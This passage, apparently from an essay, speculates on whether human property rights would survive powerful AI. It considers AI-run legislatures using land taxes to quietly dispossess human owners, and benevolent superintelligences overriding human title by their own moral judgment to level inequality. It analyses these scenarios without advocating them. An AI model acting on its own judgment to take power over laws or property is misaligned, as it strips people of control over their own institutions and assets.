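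In the inequality, a smaller human share makes robbery less tempting. But it would probably also leave humans with less influence over the law, and lawmakers can take property legally. The amendment Assadi imagines for Alaska, for example, would be valid. In Hohfeld's terms, owners have always had a liability to whoever can change the law, and lawmakers who no longer needed the owners would have less reason not to take their property.

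A tax could dispossess human owners less conspicuously than an amendment. Suppose the let flat in England brings in £15,000 a year, and the land under it would be worth £600,000 to a company that wanted to build a data centre there. An annual tax of 5% on the value of land would cost the owner £30,000, twice the rent. The owner would soon have to sell. The tax would apply to every landowner, human or AI, so it might not alarm AI investors as a seizure would. An AI registrar would record the sale correctly, and an AI judge would find nothing wrong with it.

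AIs that cared about people might set human title aside too. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers superintelligences benevolent enough to level out inequalities, either at once or after letting the rich enjoy their position for a generation or two. The article offers little hope of this, because AI companies would have to tell their systems to follow the systems' own moral judgment. If it happened, a billionaire would lose a great deal and most people would probably gain.

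Honouring title would do little for humans who own nothing. If human work lost its value, a tenant with no savings would have no wages to pay the rent, and an AI court that respected the landlord's title would order the tenant out. Mowshowitz points out that in a world as rich as the one these writers imagine, a very small tax could support every living person. The tenant would depend on AIs keeping the power to tax and using it for that purpose.
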